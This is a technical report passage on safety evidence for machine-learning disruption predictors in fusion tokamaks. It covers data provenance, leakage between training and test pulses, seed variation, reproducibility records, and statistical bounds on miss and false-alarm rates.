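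Developers often compensate for the rarity of disruptions by repeating examples of them, or generating artificial variants, until the training set contains as many disruptions as quiet shots. This can help the network learn the signs of a disruption, but it changes the meaning of the output. Suppose 4 percent of real shots disrupt, but half of those in the training set do. A score of 80 percent then means that the evidence favours a disruption by four to one. In real operation, quiet shots outnumber disruptions by 24 to one, so the same evidence gives odds of four to 24, a probability of about 14 percent. An engineer who set the alarm threshold without this correction would get far more false alarms than expected. Michoski and colleagues warn of a similar distortion in models that estimate how long a plasma will survive.

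Simulation can supply combinations that the machine has never run. The 2026 study on equilibrium reconstruction generated synthetic plasmas by varying the coil currents and the plasma's pressure and current terms, then solving the equation for magnetic force balance. It kept the machine's geometry fixed throughout, so a network can't learn from these examples what a displaced coil looks like. The equation also assumes a plasma in equilibrium, so the examples don't cover one that is losing confinement. More elaborate simulations do model disruptions, but only through the physics built into them. The developers of *DisruptionPy*, a software package for studying disruptions, note that no first-principles theory can yet fully predict disruptions.

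Physicists can provoke real instabilities on a small machine, or at low plasma current, where a disruption does less damage. The National Academies committee suggests specialised test ranges for similar reasons. However, physicists choose the cause of each provoked disruption, so the data may never include one caused by a failed power supply or a flake of wall material falling into the plasma. The team also has to argue that what it learned at low current still holds at full current, where it most needs the warning.

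### Fermilab's plan for accelerator data

Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, runs its accelerators from a single control system with more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings. Staff can reach 30,000 of these only through electronics introduced over 50 years ago. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) sets out what has to change before staff can routinely use machine learning there. Its main aim is a reliable beam, but much of what it proposes would also serve as safety evidence.

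Miceli and colleagues want every data point to include a defined measurement, time, context and payload. The measurement covers the conversion to physical units and its uncertainty. Users need to know whether the timestamp marks the start, middle or end of the measurement. Fermilab currently uses at least five time-stamping methods, and Miceli and colleagues recommend a single master clock. The context includes the accelerator's settings and its place in the operating sequence, so that an analyst can tell a deliberate change from drift. The payload is the data's format and type, which staff often have to learn from the engineer who set up the signal.

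Their own document contains an example of the problem. One passage gives the cycle of the Booster, one of the accelerators, as 66.6 or 50 microseconds, but a table gives 30 milliseconds for its acceleration alone, so the first figures are presumably in milliseconds. A training program would not make this correction, which a physicist would make at a glance.

To enforce quality, software would mark periods as good when all four features are within tolerance. It would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of important parameters such as calibration coefficients. Readings with different hashes come from different conditions. Comparing hashes would reveal a changed calibration factor, but not the replaced coil whose factor nobody updated.

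Miceli and colleagues set no numerical tolerances, because these depend on how the data are used. An operator who monitors the level in a cooling tank to schedule a refill can tolerate a clock error of a minute. The same error would make the data useless for the plasma network.

The plan divides the life of a model into 13 steps in four phases.

| Phase | Steps | People |
|---|---|---|
| Manage data | Get the data; define subsets; label them | Machine and instrument experts, machine-learning developer |
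| Develop model | Choose a measure of success; prepare the data; build and improve a baseline; save the model | The same group |
| Prepare for use | Connect live data; define monitoring measures; package and register the model; test all components | Developer, machine expert, software engineers |
| Operate | Take regular inventory of deployed models; maintain them and respond to alarms | Developer as steward, with operators |

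Miceli and colleagues propose registries that link each model to its exact data, code and software environment, so that another team could rebuild it. Every automation would have a primary and a secondary owner, and staff would watch for automations that interfere with each other. Control loops that must respond in under 10 microseconds would run on hardware beside the machine, which often requires a simplified model. Developers would have to compare that model with the original on held-out data before using it. The proposal is weakest on approval, because it calls for sign-off by the department responsible for each machine but doesn't specify what evidence should lead the department to refuse a model, which a safety case has to settle.

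The use cases come from interviews across the laboratory. Miceli and colleagues expect the greatest early benefit from monitoring support systems. Microphones could pick up abnormal sounds from pumps and fans, and models could forecast failures in cooling or vacuum equipment and predict when supplies will run out. Statistical monitoring of the beam would complement the existing machine protection. Other automations would steer and focus the beam, or raise its power slowly enough for the radioactive-water cooling to keep up.

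Starting with support systems seems wise, since a false alarm there usually leads only to an inspection. Most of Fermilab's present automations are at level 1 or below on a scale from 0 (constant human control) to 4 (minimal human involvement). The modernisation project will supply data and tools but won't build the automations, so no results yet show whether the framework improves them.

### Article 10 and ISO/IEC 5259

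European law requires much of the same documentation. Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Training, validation and test data must suit the system's intended purpose and represent it well enough. They must also be complete and without errors, but only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary on the same page leaves out this qualification and says "free of errors", which no tokamak archive could achieve and the law does not require.

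Article 10 also requires suitable practices for managing the data, covering their origin, labelling and cleaning, the assumptions about what they measure, and whether there are enough of them. Developers have to identify gaps and ways to address them, and look for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as a plasma controller's do. The data must also reflect the particular setting in which the system will work, which for a tokamak would include its sensors and operating range. The article gives no numerical thresholds, so the developer still has to derive them from the hazards.

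ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning. Part 2 provides a quality model, measures and guidance on reporting (ISO, 2024). Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but does not define detailed methods or metrics (ISO, 2025). Part 4 covers processes. According to IEC (2025), Part 5 helps an organisation's governing body oversee all this work throughout the life of the data. The series is generic, so a laboratory could have an exemplary data management process and still have labels that are 50 milliseconds late. The series is most useful for making sure that someone is responsible for checking the data.

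### Shared archives and formats in fusion

Many fusion laboratories are working towards the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *FAIR-MAST* makes MAST recordings available through a searchable index and public interfaces, and *An Open Data Service for Supporting Research in Machine Learning* extends the approach to the authority's other tokamaks, MAST Upgrade and JET.

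Laboratories also need a common data format. ITER's Integrated Modelling and Analysis Suite (IMAS) includes a Data Dictionary that standardises the names, units, structure and accompanying information for fusion data from any machine. According to *Open sourcing IMAS*, ITER kept the software behind passwords from 2012. *Release of IMAS infrastructure and physics models as open source* (Pinches, Hoenen and colleagues, 2025) announced its public release in December 2025. A common dictionary would help prevent the mix-up between amperes and kiloamperes, but it can't reveal that a coil reads 10 percent low. *MGKDB* (2026), which describes a database of plasma turbulence simulations based on IMAS, similarly notes that a standard format makes comparisons easier to audit but doesn't replace physical judgement.

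DisruptionPy began as a collection of scripts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and became a shared set of validated routines for extracting physical quantities from raw recordings (Trevisan, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Researchers choose their shots and a common series of times, and the software interpolates the signals to match. They still have to check that no interpolated value uses a later reading, which would be a form of data leakage. When someone corrects an error in the shared code, everyone benefits, but until then everyone has the same error, so agreement between two laboratories using it may not be independent evidence.

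### Open data and its limits

Open data let outsiders find mistakes that the developers missed, but most fusion data are not open. Of the five machines that DisruptionPy supports, only MAST, which closed in 2013, has open access, and the others may require permission from the host institution. Companies and laboratories building new machines have commercial reasons to keep their data private. Ownership can also delay release even when everyone is willing. ITER's *Fusion world* explains that ITER needs permission from outside intellectual property owners before it can open parts of the IMAS software.

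Security is another reason to limit data sharing, since detailed knowledge of a control system could help an attacker. Fermilab's plan addresses this by copying selected data to storage outside the control network's firewall, so that researchers can study the recordings without connecting to the machine. Export rules are harder to address through system design, because they can restrict the transfer of technical data to particular countries even if the data's licence permits it.

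The International Atomic Energy Agency is testing a compromise in which data owners contribute to a shared catalogue but choose who can access their data. Gahle and Barbarino (2026), in *The IAEA Fusion Data Lake Project*, report that the catalogue so far covers or is adding machines in Britain, Japan and the United States, with a Chinese tokamak to follow. Owners can open their data to the public, any registered user, approved institutions, or individually approved people. They must attach a licence and declare that they have the authority to share the data. Gahle and Barbarino don't mention export control, which an international catalogue will probably have to address.

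For a safety case, the most restrictive level of access may be enough. An independent assessor needs to inspect the raw readings, labels and exclusions, but the public doesn't. The laboratory could publish its coverage table, its labelling rules and a hash of the data set while keeping the recordings closed. Outsiders could then criticise the choice of data, and the assessor could confirm that the files under review were the ones used for the published table.

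## Reproducibility and what it contributes to assurance

An assessor can use a hash to confirm that they have the same files as the developers, but not that those files produce the published miss rate or that the network in the control room is the one that achieved it. Engineers check the last two by repeating part of the work, and what they learn depends on which part they repeat.

### Reruns, replications and deployed builds

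A rerun means executing the original code on the original data again. If the plasma team reports that its network missed 4 percent of instabilities, and an assessor's rerun also gives 4 percent, the number came from those files. On the same computer, the match should be exact. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) treats bitwise identical results as the norm for deterministic hardware and as essential for debugging. But a rerun also repeats every mistake in the code and data. On Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call this definition of reproducibility too narrow, because a result caused by a bug would pass.

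In an independent replication, a second team writes its own code and ideally labels its own pulses. If the team finds a similar miss rate, the network's performance probably reflects patterns in the plasma rather than quirks in the first team's code. A replication could also reveal the late labels from the earlier example, which rerunning the original code on the same data would not.

Engineers also have to show that the deployed build (the compiled program on the control computer) responds to each input as the tested network did, which neither check establishes. Otherwise, the verification results may not apply to the deployed build.

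Even attempts to rerun published work often fail. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) describes how two editors of a journal issue spent 13 months trying to confirm the results of 12 papers and succeeded for seven. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues are more optimistic in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). They examined 56,800 conference papers and found that the share offering both code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. They also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 percent, but this estimate relies on an earlier project that tried to reproduce only 22 papers. That project reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data, and five of the 15 that shared only data.

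### One pulse in both training and test data

Data leakage gives a model information in training that it would not have in use. In fusion it can happen when a developer cuts pulses into short pieces.

Some magnetic disturbances rotate with the plasma, then slow down and stop. Physicists call the result a locked mode, and it can cause a disruption. Clark, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *CNN-Based Locked Mode Detection and Prospects for Prediction Utilizing Density Fluctuation Signals*, trained a network to recognise the slowing on DIII-D, an American tokamak. They cut 121 pulses into about 42,600 examples. Each example contains ten time points spread over 90 milliseconds, and a new example starts every 10 milliseconds, so consecutive examples share nine of their ten time points.

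Suppose a developer shuffled these examples and put 80 percent in the training set and 20 percent in the test set. A test example would have no immediate neighbour in the training set only if both its neighbours also landed in the test set, which has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96 percent of test examples would be near copies of labelled examples the network had already seen. The network could then score well by memorising individual pulses, which is useless in operation because every pulse is new.

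The remedy is to assign whole pulses to one set or the other. *Plasma Confinement State Classification in Fusion Power Plants* (2026) does this with 8,102 snapshots from only 260 pulses. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) assigns pulses to sets before cutting them into pieces, so pieces of one pulse can't end up in different sets.

Pulses from the same day also resemble each other. Clark and colleagues therefore sorted theirs by date into ten blocks and trained ten networks, testing each on a different block. This reduces the leakage but doesn't remove it, because a day that straddles the boundary between two blocks can supply both training and test pulses. Almost all of the networks also trained on some pulses that came after those in their test block, which would be impossible for a network predicting new pulses in a control room.

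Rousseau and colleagues trained the same networks twice on MAST data, once with pulses split at random and once with the two latest campaigns held back for testing. For the tasks that involve forecasting instabilities and disruptions, the average error of their basic network rose from 0.37 with the random split to 1.42 with the later campaigns, on a scale where 1 is the normal variation of the signal. In one forecast of X-ray signals, the error rose from 0.27 to 3.06, while assuming that the signal would keep its last value gave an error of 0.16. They suspect that someone recalibrated or tuned the sensors between campaigns. If so, much of the gap would be due to distribution shift rather than leakage, but a team that used only the random split would have missed both problems.

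### From counting leaks to measuring them

The best-known evidence on leakage is Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. It collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. By May 2024, the list on the Princeton University page had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Fusion is not among the fields, probably because nobody has audited it.

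Kapoor and Narayanan sort leaks into eight types under three headings: poor separation of training and test data, inputs the model could not legitimately have, and test data that don't represent the situation the claim is about. They put dependent samples, such as slices of one pulse, under the last heading. For a plasma network, an illegitimate input might be a quantity the laboratory calculates only after the pulse has ended. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) avoids such inputs by using only signals available in the machine's real-time data chain.

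Correcting leakage can overturn a conclusion. Several political scientists had reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models' advantage disappeared.

Engineers can't tell from a count of affected papers which types of data leakage to look for first. Two 2026 studies address this by running the same analysis with and without each leak. Both use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) covers 2,047 data sets, and *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) makes 600 paired comparisons on eight data sets.

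Roth and Sharma both found that rescaling the data before splitting them, a mistake that textbooks stress, made almost no difference. In Roth's study, using the test scores to choose among ten versions of a model raised the score by 0.040. Sharma found that copying a fifth of the test examples into the training set raised the score by 0.026 for random forests, which memorise easily, but by only 0.007 for logistic regression. A large neural network can also memorise, so the plasma team should worry more about near copies of test examples in the training set than about rescaling.

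Neither study included neural networks, and both mostly used data with independent rows, unlike slices of a pulse. However, Roth found that random splits hide leakage across time, which added 0.023 on average in the 14 data sets with real dates. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that published accuracy rises with the severity of leakage, but the studies it compares also differ in other ways.

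### Seeds and the best of several runs

A network's starting values and the order of its training examples are random. Both depend on a seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, so the same code and data produce a different network when the seed changes.

In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained each of 186 set-ups 100 times with different seeds. Models that forecast time series, the kind of data closest to plasma signals, produced nearly three times as many unusually bad results as image classifiers. Most earlier studies used between three and ten runs. If one run in 100 goes badly wrong, there is a 90 percent chance that a study with ten runs will include no bad run.

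An overall score can also hide large variation in accuracy on individual classes. Coakley and Gundersen cite an experiment in which software and hardware effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent, but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 percent. This matters for a warning network, which protects the machine by detecting the rare unstable class.

Variation between runs becomes misleading when developers report only their best run. In one of Roth's experiments, taking the best of ten seeds instead of the average added 0.045 to AUC. In another, the gain was 0.016 for random forests, so the typical gain is uncertain. The gain was largest in small data sets, at 0.137 with 50 examples compared with 0.007 with 5,000.

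Tokamak studies often have few pulses. *Classification of tokamak plasma confinement states with convolutional recurrent neural networks* (2019) used 54, half of them for testing. It reports the best of three runs, taken from the point in training where the test scores were highest. The paper describes this procedure, so readers can discount the scores, but they can't tell by how much.

The plasma team would face the same temptation. It reserves about 20 unstable pulses a year for verification, and a network that misses one of them just meets the 5 percent limit. A network with a true miss rate of 10 percent has a 39 percent chance of missing no more than one in 20. If the team trained five such networks and reported the best, the chance that at least one would pass would be 92 percent if their misses were independent, but lower in practice because networks trained on the same data tend to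 miss the same pulses. Choosing among seeds is acceptable if the team does it on the internal test data and then verifies the chosen network once, on pulses not used in the choice.

### What a checklist can establish

REFORMS is a checklist for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on its 32 items. To complete it, researchers provide the exact data set and code version, the computing environment, and a script that regenerates every result. They also explain how they chose the model they report and how they handled dependent or duplicate samples. To explain how it handled dependent samples, a fusion team would have to say whether it had split its data by pulse.

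*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that someone who fabricated a result could easily complete the REFORMS checklist. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) adds that most research on checklists judges them by how well authors report their work, not by whether anyone managed to reproduce it.

Coakley and colleagues found that code and data sharing was already increasing before the big AI conferences introduced checklists. Reporting of some checklist items did change afterwards. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the share of papers that specified their hardware grew by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist arrived in 2019 and by 11.7 afterwards. Checklists seem able to make authors report such details. For a safety case, an assessor should still run the reproduction script, and should look beyond REFORMS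 to assess the deployed build, which no REFORMS item covers.

### Records for rebuilding a deployed model

The provenance records described earlier cover the data. To rebuild the network itself, the plasma team needs more.

| Record | What the team keeps | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Hash of the files; list of pulses in each set; version of the labels | An added pulse or changed label alters the network unnoticed |
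| Code | Exact version of the preparation and training code, with all settings | A rebuild uses a different filter or training rate |
| Seeds | The seed for every source of random numbers | A rebuild gives a different network |
| Libraries | Version of every package and compiler | An update changes a default or the order of a calculation |
| Hardware | Models of processor and graphics card | Rounding differs between machines |
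| Conversion | Version of the conversion tool; numerical precision; hash of the final program | Engineers test one program and run another |
| Regression tests | Recorded pulses with expected warnings and tolerances | A new version misses an instability that the old one caught |

Even with complete training records, a team may not be able to reproduce the identical network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a routine that sets the seed separately for several parts of the software, but warns that the strictest settings can slow training and may still not cover every operation. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which fixing the seeds produced identical results on one computer but not on another. The team should therefore archive the trained network as well as the training records. It needs the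 records to correct a label and retrain, or to find out why the network failed after an accident.

Conversion to real-time code changes the arithmetic, especially if the control computer stores numbers at lower precision. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.700, a warning requires three consecutive scores above it, and conversion changes the third score from 0.7003 to 0.6998. The count starts again, and a warning that was just in time comes 30 milliseconds late. Comparing average scores before and after conversion would not reveal this, so the team has to compare the time of each warning on every pulse.

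Regression tests replay the same recorded pulses through the control computer after every change. They should report the result for each pulse as well as the totals, because an old network and its replacement might each miss four instabilities in 100 without missing the same four, and one that only the new network misses might be the most damaging kind.

The tolerances also need thought. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* cites a study of 114 software projects in which changing the seed made more than 400 tests fail. If a test passes with only one seed, the team has to work out whether the test is too strict or has exposed a real weakness. If developers keep adjusting the network until it passes, the replayed pulses effectively become training data, and the team needs fresh ones for verification.

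### Why retraining reopens the safety case

Retraining can change every parameter in a network. The hazard analysis, the requirements, and the methods for labelling and splitting the data usually still apply. The verification results do not carry over automatically, because they describe the old network.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in other respects. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 99.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, they then tried to prove, for 100 images, that no change to the image below a certain size could alter the network's answer. They succeeded for 54 percent of the images on average, but with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. The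 accuracies were so close partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4 percent. Even so, a robustness proof for one of these networks would provide very little evidence about the robustness of another.

A team that trains with many seeds learns how often its training procedure produces a network that meets the requirements, for example 98 times out of 100. This is useful if the team expects to retrain often, and it may justify a shorter set of tests for each new network. This result can't replace those tests, because the machine will run a single network, which might be one that fails.

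Test results still apply to a network that is never retrained, but they become less relevant as the machine it runs on changes. *Real-time Tokamak Equilibrium Reconstruction Under Limited Experimental Data via Physics-Grounded Synthetic Pre-training* lists hardware upgrades, new ways of operating and sensor drift among the changes between campaigns. The team could decide in advance which changes trigger retraining, and budget for new verification each time.

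### Repeatable errors and stable behaviour

If nobody can obtain the 4 percent miss rate again, an assessor can't tell whether it came from the network's skill, test data leaking into training, a lucky seed or a typing error, and so has good reason to give the figure little weight. An unrepeatable training run is less serious than an unrepeatable test, because if the team has archived the network, an independent group can test it on new pulses. Those results are evidence about that network even if nobody could train it again.

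A reproducible network can still be unsafe. If it was trained on data from a coil with reversed polarity, it will make the same error on the same instability every time, on every computer. This repeatability helps engineers find the cause, but it does not protect the vessel wall in the meantime.

Exact repetition can also be the wrong target. A network whose scores differ in the fourth decimal place between computers, but whose warnings arrive on time across the whole range of expected noise, would be a better choice for protecting a tokamak than one that gives identical digits on every computer but fails to warn when sensor noise rises by 1 percent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly says that research runs need not match bit for bit, but the experiment should be traceable, its variance known, and its conclusions independent of a single hidden seed. For the deployed program, the team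 should require an exact match of the file, which a hash can confirm in seconds, and then test the program's behaviour under noise and with missing sensors.

Live operation provides another check for leakage, because the next pulse can't have been in the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan note that engineers commonly look for leaks by deploying a model on a small scale, and that a rough estimate of performance is often enough for a product. A protection function needs a more precise estimate. A year in shadow mode would give the plasma team about 100 new unstable pulses to test the network on, provided nobody retrained it during that time.

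## Statistical testing of disruption predictors

Even if the plasma team's network gave timely warning of all 100 or so instabilities during its year in shadow mode, the team would still have to work out how low a miss rate that record supports. The same question applies to the many published tests of disruption predictors. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* lists predictors that have run live on JET, DIII-D, the Korean tokamak KSTAR, and the Chinese tokamaks EAST and J-TEXT.

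### Four measures of performance

The detection rate is the share of disruptions for which the alarm comes early enough to be useful, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false-alarm rate is either the share of normal pulses that set off an alarm or the number of false alarms per hour of normal plasma. Warning time is the interval between the alarm and the disruption. Calibration is how well the predictor's probabilities match how often disruptions occur. If a well-calibrated predictor gives a 20 percent risk on 500 occasions, a disruption follows on about 100 of them.

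How early an alarm must come depends on the response it triggers. The EXL-50U developers required 15 milliseconds of warning, while *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* required 40, based on the minimum activation time of ITER's mitigation system. An orderly shutdown of ITER at full current takes at least 60 seconds, so *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* can't be right for that case when it states that 50 to 100 milliseconds would let a control system end the plasma gracefully. Requiring more warning makes detection harder, so a fair comparison of detection rates from two studies has to account for the warning time each required.

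Very short pulses need a different approach. In ADITYA, an Indian tokamak, the plasma lasts about 120 milliseconds, and an earlier predictor gave at most 8 milliseconds of warning. *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the first 35 or 40 milliseconds to predict whether the pulse will disrupt, so that operators can avoid using one stage of the power supply in pulses predicted to disrupt. With data from 1,178 pulses, 541 of them disruptive, the method reached an AUC of 0.87, where guessing scores 0.5. This may be good enough to protect a power supply, but the method doesn't predict when the disruption will come, so it couldn't be used to time an injection of gas.

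### What a record without misses can show

If a predictor misses each disruption independently with probability *p*, the chance that it misses none of *n* disruptions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true miss rate were any higher, the predictor would have no misses less than one time in 20. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

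If a predictor misses none of 100 instabilities, the result supports a miss rate of no more than about 3 percent. The plasma team needs to show only that the rate is no more than 5 percent, for which 59 instabilities without a miss would be enough.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a predictor's miss rate is below 1 percent takes 299 disruptions without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the predictor misses one, the team needs 473 disruptions in total. Even a predictor with a true miss rate of 0.1 percent has about a one in four chance of missing at least one of the 299. If 3 to 4 percent of pulses disrupt, as at JET, collecting 299 disruptions takes about 7,500 to 10,000 pulses.

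The same method applies to failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), and the upper bound on λ is 3/*T*. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand machines running continuously would take about 340 years. Claims of such a low rate therefore have to rest mostly on redundancy, analysis or proof.

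All of these figures assume that the trials are independent, that the test conditions match those in service, that the predictor doesn't change, and that someone recognises every failure. Tokamak pulses may not be independent, because physicists often repeat nearly the same pulse many times in a day. If the 299 disruptions came from 30 days, and the predictor tended to catch or miss a whole day's disruptions together, the evidence would be closer to 30 trials and the bound closer to 10 percent. Developers can also break the assumption of an unchanged predictor without noticing, by correcting the network after each miss and restarting the count. If they keep doing this, they will eventually get a clean run by luck.

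Detection and false-alarm rates measured on a small test set are uncertain, even when they look impressive. In *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a large network on camera images and sensor signals, then used it to teach a smaller one that needs only the signals. They report a detection rate of 100 percent for the large network and 91.66 percent for the small one, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.73 percent. The test set contained 24 disruptive pulses and 73 normal ones, so the networks caught 24 and 22 disruptions, and each gave two false alarms. Catching 24 out of 24 disruptions is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 12 percent, and two false alarms in 73 normal pulses are compatible with a true rate of about 8 percent. The difference between the two networks could easily be due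 to chance. Chen and colleagues also left out disruptions that occurred while the plasma current was rising or falling, so these bounds apply only to the steady part of a pulse.

### Why most alarms can be false

A predictor with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can still give mostly false alarms if disruptions are rare. If 20 of 1,000 pulses disrupt, a predictor with 95 percent detection and a 5 percent false-alarm rate catches 19 disruptions but also gives alarms in 49 of the 980 normal pulses. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28 percent, are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.9 percent.

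The calculation treats each pulse as one trial with the same two rates, whatever its length and purpose. But a long pulse offers more opportunities for a false alarm than a short one, and an experiment near the machine's limits will probably cause more false alarms than a routine pulse. The disruption rate can also change once operators act on the alarms. If they use early warnings to steer away from disruptions, fewer of the remaining pulses disrupt, and a larger share of the remaining alarms are false.

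### ITER's disruption limit is not an accuracy target

*Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) gives a target disruption rate of around 1 percent for operation at high current and energy. The targets for successful mitigation are about 95 percent for the thermal quench, when the plasma suddenly loses its heat, and 99 percent for the current quench, when its current then dies away. If the 1 percent refers to pulses, meeting these targets would still leave, on average, one unmitigated thermal quench in 2,000 pulses and one unmitigated current quench in 10,000.

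The 1 percent refers to the disruption rate, not to a predictor's error rate. If 1 percent of pulses disrupted, a predictor that never gave an alarm would be 99 percent accurate, yet every disruption would go unmitigated. Even a perfect predictor would not lower the disruption rate if it only triggered mitigation, because mitigation makes a disruption less severe without preventing it. To lower the rate, the control system has to avoid the instability or shut the plasma down in time. *Requirements for Triggering the ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (de Vries, Pautasso and colleagues, 2016) accordingly treats prevention as an essential part of ITER's control system, with mitigation as the backup.

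The success rate required of the predictor depends on the mitigation targets and the reliability of the equipment. If the injection system works in 99.5 percent of cases when triggered in time, timely triggers would be needed for about 95.5 percent of thermal quenches and 99.5 percent of current quenches. To reach the second figure, Lehnen expects ITER to combine prediction with disruption detection, which recognises a disruption already under way. A trigger from detection may come too late for the thermal quench but still in time for the current quench.

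False alarms do harm here too, because the injection destroys a healthy plasma. When the EXL-50U team fired its gas valve at a plasma, the thermal quench began about 5 milliseconds later. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, ITER would have about 50 forced shutdowns in 1,000 pulses on top of its ten disruptions. Lehnen describes a disruption budget, in which staff add up how much of the components' lifetime each disruption has used. Forced shutdowns would presumably count against it as well. The size of the budget has not been settled. In *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities*, Loarte, de Vries and colleagues (2025) ask for measurements of heat, forces and electron beams from other tokamaks to help determine it.

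### A live test on later pulses

Engineers at the Chinese company ENN worked with university researchers on a neural network to predict disruptions in the company's EXL-50U device. They used 802 pulses and eight signals, including plasma current, density, position and radiation. They first shuffled whole pulses into five groups and tested on each group in turn. The network caught 84.1 percent of disruptions and gave false alarms in 7.2 percent of normal pulses. They then ran it live on 160 later pulses, where it caught 42 of 51 disruptions (82.4 percent) and gave false alarms in 18 of 109 normal pulses (16.5 percent).

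The detection rate held up, but the false alarm rate more than doubled. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, because 18 false alarms in 109 would be improbable if the true rate were below about 11 percent. The developers had warned that shuffling pulses from different periods makes results look better, as it did with the MAST data. A different alarm threshold might explain part of the increase, but distribution shift is the more plausible explanation.

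In the live test, 42 of the 60 alarms (70 percent) were true. This share depends heavily on how often the machine disrupts, and disruptions occurred in almost a third of the test pulses. With the same detection and false alarm rates but disruptions in only 2 percent of pulses, about 9 percent of the alarms would be true.

The timing results are more reassuring. The whole chain from sensor to command took longer than 1 millisecond in only three of 10,000 measurements. However, the developers excluded the first 200 milliseconds after start-up, when the software is slower, and they recommend warming it up before the pulse.

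### Alarms tied to a time horizon

Most predictors learn to recognise a plasma that is heading for a disruption, but not to predict when the disruption will come. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, from September 2026, compares this approach with two others. Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, models the distribution of the time remaining before a disruption. A fixed-horizon predictor estimates only whether a disruption will occur within a set time, such as the next 120 milliseconds.

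The fixed-horizon label normally jumps from 0 to 1 at the horizon, although nothing in the plasma changes abruptly at that moment, so the study also tested a smoothed label. On DIII-D, for example, the smoothed label is 0 until 120 milliseconds before the disruption, then rises gradually to reach 1 at 40 milliseconds before it.

The study used archives from DIII-D, EAST and the American tokamak Alcator C-Mod, and kept a fifth of each machine's pulses for the final test. It used separate pulses to set an alarm threshold that about 1 percent of normal pulses would trigger. These are the results for the smoothed label, averaged over three training seeds.

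| Tokamak | Disruptions caught at least 40 ms ahead | Share of alarms that were useful | False alarms per 24 hours of normal plasma | Normal plasma in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcator C-Mod | 23% | 36% | 1,549 | 7 minutes |
| DIII-D | 41% | 37% | 238 | 87 minutes |
| EAST | 76% | 82% | 52 | 156 minutes |

The smoothed label beat the survival models on all three machines. On C-Mod, however, a random forest, a much older kind of model, caught 29 percent of disruptions but raised about 4,600 false alarms per 24 hours.

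Counting false alarms by time is an improvement, because a rate per pulse means little when pulses last anywhere from a fraction of a second to many minutes. At EAST's rate of 52 per 24 hours, a ten-minute plasma would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm. But the test contained far less than 24 hours of plasma. The rates in the table correspond to roughly 7 false alarms on C-Mod, 14 on DIII-D and 6 on EAST for each trained network. Even if a predictor raised no false alarms in EAST's 156 minutes, the 3/*T* rule would support only the claim that its rate was below about 28 per 24 hours.

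The results also depended heavily on the training seed. On DIII-D, the three seeds scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines detection with the share of alarms that were useful. The networks' ability to rank disruptive pulses above normal ones varied much less, which suggests that the alarm threshold caused much of the variation. DIII-D had only 664 normal pulses for setting the threshold, so one that lets through 1 percent of them depends on about seven pulses.

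The scoring rule counts any alarm before the deadline as a detection, no matter how early, so a spurious alarm in the first second of a pulse counts as a success if the plasma happens to disrupt ten seconds later. For the networks that learned only whether a pulse would disrupt, the median successful alarm came more than a second before the disruption on both DIII-D and EAST. Their scores often rose early in normal pulses too, according to the study.

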